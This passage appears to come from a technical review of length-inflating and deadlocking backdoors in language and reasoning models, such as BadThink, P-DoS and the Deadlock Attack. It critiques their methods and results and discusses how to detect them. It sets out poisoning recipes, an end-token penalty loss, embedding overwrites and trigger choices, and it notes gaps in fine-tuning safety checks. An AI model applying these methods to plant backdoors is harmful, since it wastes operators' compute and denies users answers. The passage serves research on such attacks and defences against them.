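| *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* | Unmodified | 525 tokens | 917 tokens |
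| Zhang and colleagues, *AdaptThink* | Unmodified | 682 tokens, 87.9% | 3,674 tokens, 90.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *AdaptThink* | Unmodified, thinking skipped | 283 tokens, 85.1% | 697 tokens, 80.6% |
| Ling and colleagues | Unmodified | 1,629 tokens, 92.6% | 4,141 tokens, 92.4% |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | Unmodified | – | 4,145 tokens, 90.0% |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | Unmodified, thinking skipped | – | 830 tokens, 79.0% |

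Even with two repetitions of the trigger, which was supposed to make it overthink, the backdoored model wrote less than any of the averages for the unmodified model in its normal state. With one repetition, it wrote 704 tokens on MATH-500 and solved 61% of the problems. When Zhang and colleagues, in *AdaptThink*, forced the unmodified model to skip its thinking, it wrote 697 tokens and solved 80.6%.

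These comparisons are rough. Published averages for the same model on GSM8K differ by a factor of three, probably because researchers used different questions, prompts and generation caps. The figure of 917 tokens on MATH-500 is unusually low. That test capped outputs at 4,000 tokens, but only 7% of them reached the cap, so its problems may also have been easier. Yi and colleagues may have graded answers more strictly than others did, but only a very unusual sample or grader would turn an accuracy of 90% into 45%.

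The clean training samples are a more likely cause. Most of the original solutions in the datasets that Yi and colleagues used are under 500 tokens long. In the puzzle example, the backdoored model's output without the trigger contains the calculator notation found in the arithmetic of GSM8K's human-written solutions, which suggests that the model learned to imitate them. Fine-tuning on these solutions seems to have taught it to abandon its own, much longer style of reasoning.

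The comparison model cannot reveal this problem, because Yi and colleagues trained it on the same kind of short solutions, and on three times as many of them. On CoT-Flan, a set of common-sense and logic questions, the QwQ comparison model, trained only on clean samples, answered 52% correctly, while the backdoored QwQ answered 86% correctly without any trigger. The comparison model is therefore a poor baseline for normal behavior.

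The drop in accuracy makes the backdoor easier to detect. A developer who downloads the poisoned model can compare it with the original DeepSeek-R1-7B's published score on MATH-500 and would see that it solves about half as many problems. An attacker could probably avoid the drop by using the model's own long traces as clean samples, but Yi and colleagues did not test whether the repetitions would still control the length.

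### Why BadReasoner's accuracy rises

On MATH-500, the trigger raised accuracy by 16 to 32 points, depending on the model and the attack strength, whereas an attack that only wastes tokens should leave accuracy unchanged. Yi and colleagues suggest that the extra steps help because models tend to do better when they reason for longer. A more specific possibility is that the fine-tuning had shortened the models' normal reasoning and the trigger partly restores it. DeepSeek-R1 already double-checks results and tries second approaches before it is fine-tuned on short solutions.

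The results on GSM8K fit this. Its problems are easier and often need only a short solution, and the trigger barely changed accuracy in four of the five models, although it made their outputs two to three times as long. Only DeepSeek-R1-7B, which had the lowest accuracy without the trigger, became clearly more accurate with it.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, measured how much a longer trace normally adds to accuracy. They sampled many outputs from each of 25 models and compared a short and a long output that followed the same plan for the same question, where the long one was at least 1.5 times the length of the short one. On MATH-500, the longer outputs were 1.9 points more accurate for models in the DeepSeek-R1 family and half a point less accurate for 13 other reasoning models. Longer traces therefore made little difference to these models, which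 were reasoning at their usual length. BadReasoner's gains of 16 to 32 points suggest that its models started with much less reasoning than they needed.

Wang and Reid also labeled what the extra tokens did, without knowing which outputs were correct. Checking distinguished the longer outputs that won from those that lost, while restating and elaborating did not. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, plugging a result back into the problem also distinguished them. BadReasoner's refinement steps are mostly checks, so this padding can be expected to help.

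The poisoned samples may also have produced the gain by teaching the models something about solving problems that the short solutions did not, since DeepSeek-Chat was instructed to include additional analysis and examples in the refinement steps it wrote. Running the unmodified models on the same 100 questions, and then repeating the attack with full-length traces as the clean samples, could help separate these explanations. If the trigger merely restores ordinary reasoning, most of the gain should disappear.

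### BadThink puts a long passage before the reasoning

BadThink pads the trace with filler instead of checks. Liu and colleagues express their aims as two quantities for the attacker to maximize. The first covers ordinary questions:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(\text{Ans}(F'(x)) = \text{Ans}(F(x))\big)\Big]$$

The second covers questions with the trigger:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\big(\text{Ans}(F'(x \oplus \text{trigger})) = \text{Ans}(F(x))\big) \cdot \frac{\|\text{CoT}(F'(x \oplus \text{trigger}))\|}{\|\text{CoT}(F'(x))\|}\right]$$

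In these formulas, $F$ is the original model and $F'$ is the backdoored one. Ans is the final answer, CoT is the reasoning trace, and the double bars denote the trace's length. The function $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first quantity is the share of ordinary questions on which both models give the same answer. The second measures how much each trace is inflated, but sets that value to 0 if the answer changes.

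The second quantity is an average, though, so longer traces can make up for wrong answers. A backdoor that makes traces 20 times as long and keeps half of the answers correct scores 10, the same as one that makes them 10 times as long and keeps every answer correct. Liu and colleagues designed the poisoned samples to serve both aims and then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, rather than training the model on these quantities directly.

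In a poisoned sample, the new trace is $r' = R \oplus r$, where $r$ is the original reasoning and $R$ is a long passage placed before it. The passage should sound like the start of a careful solution without contributing any concrete steps. Liu and colleagues score a candidate passage against the clean traces $r_1, \dots, r_N$:

$$\mathcal{S}(R) = \lambda_1 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sim}(R, r_i) + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{Fluency}(R), \qquad \text{with } \|R\| > C$$

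The first term measures how closely the passage resembles real traces in subject and style, and the second measures how natural it sounds. The weights were 0.6 and 0.4. The condition on the right requires the passage to be longer than a minimum $C$ that the attacker chooses.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and graded the passages. In each round, it wrote eight candidates and graded each one from 0 to 1 on resemblance and, separately, on fluency. The procedure kept the three best passages so far and gave them to GPT-4o, with feedback, as a basis for the next eight. After three rounds, it selected the passage with the highest score. Because GPT-4o graded its own writing, a high score is weak evidence that another reader would find the passage natural.

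GPT-4o would not reliably write such a long passage at once, so Liu and colleagues had it write pieces of at least 2,000 characters, each continuing from the end of the last. They set minimum lengths of 20,000 and 40,000 for the passage but variously give the unit as words, characters and tokens. Characters seem the most likely, because the training software limited each sample to 16,384 tokens. A passage of 20,000 words or tokens would exceed that limit, but at roughly four characters per token, 20,000 and 40,000 characters come to only about 5,000 and 10,000 tokens.

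### How much longer BadThink's traces became

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 samples, 30% of them poisoned. The samples came from R1-Distill-SFT, the dataset used in the revised BoT experiments, so the clean ones contained traces from a reasoning model instead of short textbook-style solutions. The trigger was a stilted paraphrase of a common instruction. It could pass for a normal request, but few users would type it by accident.

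Each cell of the table gives the inflation ratio and then the change in accuracy with the trigger.

| Model | MATH-500, $C$ = 20,000 | MATH-500, $C$ = 40,000 | GSM8K, $C$ = 20,000 | GSM8K, $C$ = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 9.7, −21% | 17.6, −37% | 33.7, −44% | 62.6, −82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 9.5, −14% | 14.9, −8% | 40.0, −27% | 63.9, −5% |
| OpenR1-7B | 8.6, 0% | 10.7, −9% | 30.0, 0% | 51.3, −27% |
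| Light-R1-7B | 12.4, −13% | 16.4, −23% | 35.9, −40% | 57.4, −86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 7.1, +5% | 17.1, 0% | 34.1, 0% | 54.8, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9.4, 0% | 12.1, −8% | 34.6, 0% | 59.6, 0% |

The traces became about 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. The attack success rate was 100% in every setting but one, where it was 94.87%. Shorter passages also lengthened the traces. On GSM8K, minimum lengths of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 gave inflation ratios of about 4, 8 and 14.

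Liu and colleagues think the ratios are higher on GSM8K because its short, loosely structured questions invite more open-ended reasoning. Arithmetic alone may explain the difference. If the trigger adds a passage of $P$ tokens to a trace that normally has $L$ tokens, the inflation ratio is

$$\frac{P + L}{L} = 1 + \frac{P}{L}$$

and the same passage gives a higher ratio where normal traces are shorter. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the two ratios at $C$ = 20,000 imply that its normal traces are 4.6 times as long on MATH-500 as on GSM8K. The ratios at $C$ = 40,000 imply 4.5 times. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang and colleagues measured outputs 5.4 times as long, so the formula comes reasonably close. It also explains why Liu and colleagues found ratios of only about 5 on AIME problems, which call for much longer reasoning to begin with.

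Short normal traces therefore make the attack look stronger, as they do for BadReasoner. Liu and colleagues describe a typical request on the 32-billion-parameter model, for which the normal response has about 300 tokens and the triggered one about 10,000, a ratio of 33. The same 9,700 extra tokens would give a ratio of 15 if the normal response had 682 tokens, like the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model's in *AdaptThink*, and less than 4 if it had 3,674, the *AdaptThink* figure for MATH-500. The number of added tokens is a better guide to the effect than these ratios, and here, unlike in BadReasoner, it is large by any standard.

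The poisoning ratio made little difference over the range that Liu and colleagues tested. On MATH-500, the attack success rate was 100% at ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Traces were 14.9 to 17.3 times their normal length for the smaller model and 10.1 to 12.1 times for the larger one, and neither model's traces grew steadily longer as the ratio increased. Even the lowest ratio, which means 50 poisoned samples among 500, was too high to show where the attack begins to fail.

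### The same passage for every question

The search selects a single passage, and the formula for a poisoned trace puts the same $R$ before every $r$. If Liu and colleagues followed this procedure as written, all 150 poisoned samples in their main experiments began with the same several thousand tokens, and the model would have seen that text 450 times over three rounds of training. This would have strongly favored memorizing the passage and reproducing it whenever the trigger appeared.

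The owner of a dataset could find such samples with a simple search for duplicates. Someone who runs the model could find the attack just as easily, because unrelated questions would produce thinking blocks with the same opening. Liu and colleagues use a stylometric test to argue that BadThink is hard to spot, but the test relies on features such as average sentence length and punctuation, so it would not detect verbatim repetition.

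The passage may also be less convincing than its scores suggest. The printed excerpt starts with general remarks about the structure of "the problem at hand", then introduces the equation $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$, and later derives a formula for the dimension of a fractal. A reader would notice that this is out of place in an answer about the price of pens. GPT-4o compared the passage with sample traces from the whole training set, not with the question it would accompany.

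The lengths of the reasoning traces suggest that the models did more than recite. Liu and colleagues collected 50 traces from the 14-billion-parameter model to compare BadThink with OverThink, a prompt-only attack. Their lengths varied widely and often went well past 10,000 tokens, whereas pure recitation would produce more similar lengths. Measuring how much text the triggered traces share would settle whether the models were only reciting. An attacker could also write a new passage for every poisoned sample. This would be harder to detect, but the model would have to learn to write filler instead of memorizing it.

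### Repeating the reasoning instead

To show what the search for a good passage adds, Liu and colleagues also tried a cruder method. They repeated the original reasoning $k$ times, with a short linking phrase $r_e$ between the copies:

$$r' = r \oplus (r_e \oplus r)^{k-1}$$

The exponent means that the part in brackets comes $k-1$ times in a row. Liu and colleagues tested this method on DeepSeek-R1-7B.

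| Copies | MATH-500 ratio | MATH-500 accuracy change | GSM8K ratio | GSM8K accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 0% | 5.8 | −7% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0% | 8.4 | −7% |
| 9 | 36.9 | −20% | 141.3 | −18% |
| 12 | 46.0 | −12% | 203.6 | −29% |

After training on nine copies, the model wrote traces 37 times as long on MATH-500 and 141 times as long on GSM8K, whereas copying the pattern exactly would have made them about nine times as long. Somewhere between six and nine copies, the model seems to have stopped matching the number of copies in its training data, and it probably kept repeating itself until something cut it off. With fewer copies, its traces on MATH-500 were shorter than the pattern called for, and three copies made them only 1.7 times as long.

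Liu and colleagues conclude that repetition gives poor control over the length and lowers the quality of the output. The table supports the conclusion about control, but it shows little difference in accuracy between repetition and the optimized passages. With the optimized passages, the same model lost 14% and 8% on MATH-500 and 27% and 5% on GSM8K, similar to the losses with nine or twelve copies.

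### Whether BadThink preserves the answer

In Liu and colleagues' own results, BadThink made the smaller models much less accurate, although they describe it as preserving the final answer and write that the deviations they saw "never result in critical failure". With the longer passage, Light-R1-7B lost 86% of its accuracy on GSM8K and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B lost 82%, losses so large that the attack will not stay hidden for long.

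The negative changes in accuracy must be losses, although the formula in the appendix subtracts the triggered model's accuracy from the original model's, which would make them gains. If they were gains, the original DeepSeek-R1-1.5B could have solved at most 18% of the GSM8K questions, but Zhang and colleagues measured 79.0% in *AdaptThink*. It is less clear whether the numbers are percentage points or relative changes. The largest, 85.71%, is six sevenths, which could be a relative fall from 14 correct answers to 2, or a percentage-point loss of 12 correct answers among 14 questions.

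The tests were also very small. Liu and colleagues used 15 questions for each model and dataset, so a single answer changes the accuracy by almost 7 points. Some of the percentages can't come from 15 questions answered once each. The success rate of 94.87%, for instance, equals 37 out of 39, which could mean that they ran 13 questions three times each. They also report screening the inputs and removing outliers and "degenerate traces". That description seems to cover traces that loop and never reach an answer, and leaving those out would make the attack look more reliable and less harmful than it is.

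The larger models kept their accuracy better. In eight tests, DeepSeek-R1-14B and 32B lost accuracy only once, by 8%, or about one answer. But each test had only 15 questions, and a trigger that spoils none of 15 answers may still spoil up to 18% of all answers, at the 95% confidence level. The seven tests without a loss, over two models and two datasets, make a rate that high unlikely, though a loss of a few percent would be easy to miss.

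Liu and colleagues suggest that very long traces overload the attention of small models. This is plausible, because the model has to return to the original question after thousands of tokens about something else, and larger models are usually better at this. Small models might also lose their place in the passage, or reach the generation cap before they answer. Liu and colleagues recommend shorter passages for small models, but report only length and success rates for them, so it is unclear how many more answers this would keep correct.

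Accuracy rose or held steady with BadReasoner, whose padding consists of checks, but held steady at best with BadThink, whose added passage is designed to contain no useful steps. This difference fits what Wang and Reid found about filler. In another of their experiments, they rewrote traces in shorter and longer forms while keeping the same calculations, and hid the numbers so that the model had to work out the answer again. Longer explanations helped somewhat, but filler of the same length with no reasoning in it produced none of this gain.

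### A better-controlled test on summaries

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, avoided many of these problems, though they attacked models that write summaries, not reasoning models. They fine-tuned four models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters on requests for short and long summaries. They added a trigger to 2% of the requests for a short summary and paired those requests with the long summary instead. Half of all requests were for short summaries, so about 1% of the training samples were poisoned.

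They also trained each model on clean data, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and tested every model on 200 documents. The trigger made the poisoned models' summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long for legal cases and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long for news articles. In the models trained on clean data, the same words changed the length by less than 7%. The size of the effect roughly followed the training data, in which the long summaries were about five times the length of the short ones for legal cases and about three times for news.

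The longer summaries were still faithful to the documents. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model judge gave the smallest model's triggered legal summaries 4.36 for consistency with the source, compared with 4.34 when a user openly asked for a long summary. This is an easier test than BadThink's, because a long summary is a legitimate answer to a slightly different request, and the model does not have to reach the right number after a long digression.

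In a second attack, Li and colleagues used an ordinary request for a short summary as the trigger, worded slightly differently from the same request in the clean samples. After training, the models also wrote long summaries when asked for short ones in other common wordings, in some cases almost as long as if the user had asked for a long summary. Some of these wordings also lengthened the clean models' summaries, but much less. Honest users would often set off such a backdoor, especially when they want a short answer.

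## Backdoors that keep the model from ever finishing

A model backdoored with BadThink pads its reasoning but still finishes and gives an answer. Two other attacks prevent the model from finishing, so it keeps writing until it reaches the generation cap. P-DoS (poisoning-based denial of service), published in October 2024, did this to ordinary chat models by fine-tuning them. The Deadlock Attack, published a year later, does it to reasoning models by changing a single entry in the model's weights.

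### How generation ends

A language model stops when it writes an end-of-output token, which has some probability at every step. If $p_t$ is that probability at step $t$, the chance that the output runs all the way to a cap of $N$ tokens is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - p_t)$$

In a well-trained model, $p_t$ is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high once the answer is complete. An attacker therefore only needs to lower it at the few places where the model would normally stop.

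A reasoning model has to write two such tokens, first the delimiter that closes the thinking block and then, after the answer, the end-of-output token. If it never writes the closing delimiter, it keeps thinking until it reaches its token limit. OpenAI lets developers set this limit for their own requests. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a request can reach the limit before producing any visible output, and the developer still pays for the reasoning tokens.

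Software can also insert the closing delimiter itself, but the model may not then answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes keep reasoning after an inserted delimiter and later write a second one themselves. This extra reasoning was longer when the early exit was supposed to save more thinking.

Reasoning models sometimes fail to finish even without an attack, so an attacker who wants endless output can push a model towards something it already tends to do. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on AIME problems and found that all of them fell into loops at low temperature, where the software nearly always picks the most probable token. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that simple classifiers could tell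 looping from normal reasoning by the model's internal state, which began to cycle before the text repeated word for word.

### One training example for GPT-4o

In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first tried simply asking models for long outputs. They wrote 125 requests for repeated text, recursive sequences, counting, long articles and source code, with target lengths of up to 16,000 words, lines or repetitions. Across seven chat models, the average output stayed under about 2,000 tokens because the models refused or stopped early.

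They suspected that models don't write much more than the longest examples in their fine-tuning data. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service, which required at least ten examples. They used nine clean examples and one that paired a request to repeat something many times with a long, repetitive response. The longer they made this response, the more the tuned model wrote when asked to repeat something.

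For the attack itself, they extended the response to 16,384 tokens, the most GPT-4o could write at once. Training cost less than $1. They then tested 100 requests for repetition.

| Model | Output on repetition requests, clean fine-tuning | Output on repetition requests, one poisoned sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 489 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPT-4o mini | 584 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

The poisoned models repeated the requested text, but regardless of how many repetitions the user asked for. On ordinary questions, their answers were about as long as before poisoning, and GPT-4 gave them practically the same quality scores.

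This version of P-DoS has no hidden trigger. The attacker openly asks for repetition, and an honest user who made the same request would get the same long output. The poisoned sample made up a tenth of the training set, and the model was trained on it five times. Gao and colleagues did not test the effect of one such sample among the thousands in a normal dataset.

### Whether training length sets a ceiling

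The experiments do not show that fine-tuning sets a single maximum length for all of a model's outputs. Even without poisoning, GPT-3.5 reached its 4,096-token limit on every counting request with a target of 2,000 or more. When Gao and colleagues lengthened the poisoned sample for GPT-4o, only its responses to repetition requests grew, while its articles, code and counting stayed as short as before.

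Fine-tuning seems more likely to teach a model when to stop for each kind of request. Repetition is easy to extend because nothing in the text marks a natural end. With one poisoned sample that asked for a long article, the tuned GPT-4o mini averaged only 1,433 tokens, even on the exact request it was trained on. With more than one poisoned sample in the set of ten, counting and recursive sequences also ran to the limit, but articles and source code still did not.

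Any limit that fine-tuning data sets on output length is much higher for reasoning models, because their training traces often run to thousands of tokens. In the Deadlock experiments, two unmodified models each averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems.

### A hidden trigger and a missing end token

Gao and colleagues built a backdoor for attackers who control training and publish the finished model. They fine-tuned four open chat models on a public set of instructions. In 1% of the samples, they added a short, ordinary-looking phrase as the trigger and removed the end-of-output token from the response.

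Removing the token did little by itself. The model then gets no lesson in stopping from the poisoned samples, but it still gets one from the other 99%. Gao and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the effect. One replaced the response with the start of a pattern that could go on forever, such as a repeated letter. The other kept the normal response and added a term to the training loss that penalizes the end token directly:

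$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DoS}} = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(\text{end}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

$p_i(\text{end})$ is the probability of the end token at position $i$ of the $K$ positions in the response, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training minimizes this expression, which pushes the end token's probability towards zero at every position. The attack applies this loss only to poisoned samples, so the model learns to stop normally when the trigger is absent.

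The table gives the average output in tokens with the trigger, on a set of general instructions called WizardLM.

| Model | Clean fine-tuning | End token removed | Repeated pattern, end token removed | Penalty on the end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

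Lengthening the repeated pattern in a poisoned sample beyond about five tokens brought no further gain, even though the models went on to write thousands of tokens. This is more evidence that the length of the training examples does not strictly limit the length of the output. The short pattern also makes these samples much smaller than BadThink's.

The penalty also had the slight side effect of lengthening outputs when the trigger was absent. On the same instructions, the four models wrote 3% to 33% more than models fine-tuned on clean data, with almost no change in quality scores. When Gao and colleagues applied only the penalty to the poisoned samples, without the usual fine-tuning loss, LLaMA-2-7B's ordinary outputs doubled in length.

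They also attacked agents, which are models that act through software tools. A triggered coding agent wrote a short program that never stops running, and a triggered computer-use agent issued a command to wait for more than a day. With 1% of the samples poisoned, the coding attack succeeded in every test. A generation cap doesn't help here, because the model's output is short and most of the time is spent running it. The operator would need to limit how long the program can run instead.

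### What has happened to fine-tuning services

New customers can no longer repeat the GPT-4o experiment. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it. On July 2, it also closed the platform to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, so a poisoned model could still be in use after the platform stops accepting training jobs.

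Fine-tuning services check for harmful content. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes providers running classifiers over the training data and rejecting datasets with too much flagged material. As of March 2025, Microsoft did this on its Azure platform and then tested the finished model for harmful responses. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests a tuned model before allowing its use, including hate, violence and advice on illegal acts. None of the 13 concerns output length, so a page of repeated letters would presumably pass every test.

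A more thorough check might notice such a backdoor. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. All eight attacks tested aimed at harmful content, so the result does not show how well the agent would find length attacks. Still, a 16,000-token response among ten samples should be easy to notice. None of these checks applies to someone who fine-tunes an open model on their own machines.

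### How the Deadlock Attack finds its vector

A model's embedding table stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, and the model looks up that vector before processing the token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, describes a search for a vector that makes a reasoning model hesitate forever without finishing.

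The researchers started with hard problems from MATH-500 and worked solutions that DeepSeek-R1-7B had written. They placed an adjustable vector $v$ in front of each problem and marked every place where a punctuation mark ended a step of the solution. At each of these places, they measured how likely the model was to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But", and adjusted $v$ to raise that probability:

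$$\max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(P,A)}\left[\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p\big(t \mid v, P, a_1, \dots, a_j\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $P$ is a problem and $A = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ is its solution. $J$ is the set of positions with step-ending punctuation, and $T$ is the set of hesitation words. The search changes only $v$ and leaves the model's weights fixed.

The formula includes neither the output's length nor the tokens that end the output. Its effect on length probably comes from where those tokens usually appear. A model tends to close its thinking block after a complete sentence. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if "Wait" becomes nearly certain at that point, almost no probability is left for the closing delimiter. The loop may then sustain itself. In their survey of resource consumption, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the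 probability of repeating a passage rises quickly once repetition has begun.

The search needs little data. The researchers used 20 problems with 100 solutions each and made 1,000 adjustments, one solution at a time. The search also converged with a single problem, but the resulting vector worked poorly on new questions.

In a first test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers fed the vector directly into the model before each of 50 GSM8K questions. Every output reached the 4,000-token cap, compared with 2% without the vector.

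### From a vector to a trigger

Someone who uses a model through a website or an API can send only text, so the attacker needs a token whose vector has the same effect. The obvious candidate is the token with the nearest vector in the embedding table:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t} \lVert v - g(t) \rVert_2$$

where $g(t)$ is the vector for token $t$. Replacing $v$ with this token's vector destroyed the attack.

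The researchers tried to make $v$ more tolerant of such a change by adding random noise during the search. The search still succeeded when the noise was about ten times as large as the normal spread of values in the table, but the nearest token remained useless. Replacing $v$ with the nearest token every 300 steps during the search didn't help, and neither did other measures of distance. All these attempts relied on converting a vector to its nearest token, so they don't rule out an ordinary phrase with a similar effect, which an attacker might find by searching over text directly.

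The researchers' solution was to change the model. They picked a token $\tau$ to be the trigger and overwrote its entry in the table:

$$g(\tau) \leftarrow v$$

Whenever the token appears in a prompt, the model now looks up the malicious vector. All the other weights keep their original values.

The trigger's appearance doesn't change the effect. The paper suggests rare symbols, letters from another alphabet that look like ordinary ones, or common phrases. A common phrase seems a poor choice, because the overwritten entry applies wherever the token occurs. A model with a changed entry for an everyday word would lose the word's normal meaning and get stuck on innocent questions that contain it.

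### Success at 4,000 and 20,000 tokens

The main experiments covered four reasoning models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nemotron-Nano, and the Qwen and Llama versions of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers tested each on 50 questions from GSM8K, 43 from MATH-500 and 50 from the math part of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. They counted an attack as successful if the output reached 4,000 tokens. Every output reached that length when the trigger was present, and instructions to reason briefly did not prevent this.

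A cap of 4,000 tokens is low for a reasoning model and limits how large an increase in output length can be measured. The models normally averaged between 525 and 1,631 tokens on these questions, so the inflation ratios are only 2.5 to 7.6, lower than BadThink's on GSM8K. The normal outputs were so short partly because the MATH-500 questions came from the easiest level.

The researchers raised the cap to 20,000 for two of the models and added AIME problems.

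| Model | Benchmark | Outputs reaching the cap, unmodified → triggered | Average tokens, unmodified → triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | GSM8K | 0.6% → 94.0% | 1,098 → 19,357 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | MATH-500 | 2.6% → 97.7% | 3,620 → 19,899 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | MMLU-Pro math | 1.8% → 98.0% | 3,252 → 19,936 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | AIME 2024 | 13.3% → 93.3% | 12,004 → 19,639 |
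| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 0% → 100% | 709 → 20,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 2.0% → 100% | 3,852 → 20,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro math | 4.6% → 100% | 3,596 → 20,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 16.7% → 100% | 12,367 → 20,000 |

A few of Phi's triggered outputs stopped before the cap, so "deadlock" slightly overstates the effect on that model. The other two models may behave like either of these at 20,000 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the inflation ratio is 28 on GSM8K but only 1.6 on AIME, where normal outputs already use more than half of the cap.

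The two columns for MATH-500 don't seem to cover the same questions. The first test had 43 easy problems, and a rate of 97.7% fits 42 out of 43. A rate of 2.6% is impossible with 43 questions but fits 13 out of 500. The comparison on that benchmark is therefore rough, but the mismatch can't explain a gap of more than 90 points.

The printed outputs contain hardly any reasoning. The models mostly repeat "but wait", sometimes with fragments of unrelated text, so anyone who glanced at such a trace would see that something was wrong.

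### Accuracy without the trigger

Changing one entry in the embedding table should leave a model's behavior on other inputs almost unchanged. The first accuracy tests were small, and their results were mixed. Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell from 86% to 76% on 50 math questions from MMLU-Pro, a difference of five answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B fell from 93.0% to 83.7% on 43 easy MATH-500 problems, a difference of four. Other scores in the same tests rose.

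The researchers repeated the check on these two models, reportedly with 500 questions from each of six benchmarks covering math, programming, health and common sense, although the programming benchmark, HumanEval, has only 164 problems. Phi's accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points on all six. The Llama model's largest drop was 2.6 points, on MATH-500, and its other scores moved by 1.4 points or less. Differences of this size are normal when a model picks its tokens partly at random, and the design of the attack gives no reason to expect a real loss.

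The Deadlock Attack avoids the side effects of fine-tuning that could reveal BadReasoner, so comparing the backdoored model's benchmark scores with the original's would not expose the Deadlock Attack.

### A larger effect that is easier to notice

The attacks differ in what the attacker must control and in how the output ends.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What sets it off | How the output usually ends |
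|---|---|---|---|
| BadThink | Part of the fine-tuning data | Hidden trigger | Normally, with an answer |
| P-DoS on GPT-4o | The fine-tuning data | An open request for repetition | At the generation cap |
| P-DoS with a penalty on the end token | The data and the training method | Hidden trigger | At the generation cap |
| Deadlock Attack | The model's weights | Hidden trigger | At the generation cap, with no answer |

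Unlike BadThink's padding, output that never ends grows with the service's token cap. Raising the cap from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens made Deadlock's outputs about five times as long. Providers have reason to raise their caps, since higher ones help honest customers with long tasks. Gao and colleagues note that OpenAI's cap rose from 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 to 16,384 for GPT-4o.

The missing answer can expose the attack. An innocent user who set off the trigger would complain or try again. Attackers who send the trigger themselves don't care about the answer, but the operator can still see that a grade-school problem used up the token limit. One such request is weak evidence of a backdoor, since unmodified models also ran out of tokens on 13% to 17% of AIME problems, but a series of them on easy questions would be hard to explain without one. With BadThink, the operator would often have only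 the response's length as evidence.

The Deadlock Attack also has fewer ways into a system. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the vector and must write it into the embedding table, so the attack suits someone who publishes a modified model or an insider who can alter one before release. Poisoning someone else's training data is not enough, because the attacker cannot choose the exact values that training gives to a table entry.

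Someone who poisons training data could try to teach a model similar behavior with examples of endless reasoning. Liu and colleagues got runaway reasoning traces from their cruder, repetition-based samples, which suggests that poisoned data alone can sometimes make a reasoning model loop, though the attacker would have much less control over when it stops.

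## Why reasoning length is easy to implant

BoT needed only nine minutes of training on 400 examples, and Gao and colleagues needed a single poisoned sample to make GPT-4o repeat itself up to its token limit. Several features of reasoning models help explain why length backdoors take so little training. It is less clear that length is easier to plant than other behaviors, because nobody appears to have compared them.

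### Skipping takes one or two tokens

Zhu and colleagues showed how easy it is to make a model skip its thinking, even without training it. The software that runs a chat model wraps each question in a template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. They edited the template to end with an empty thinking block, an opening delimiter followed directly by a closing one. The model then had to continue from text in which its thinking already seemed to be over.

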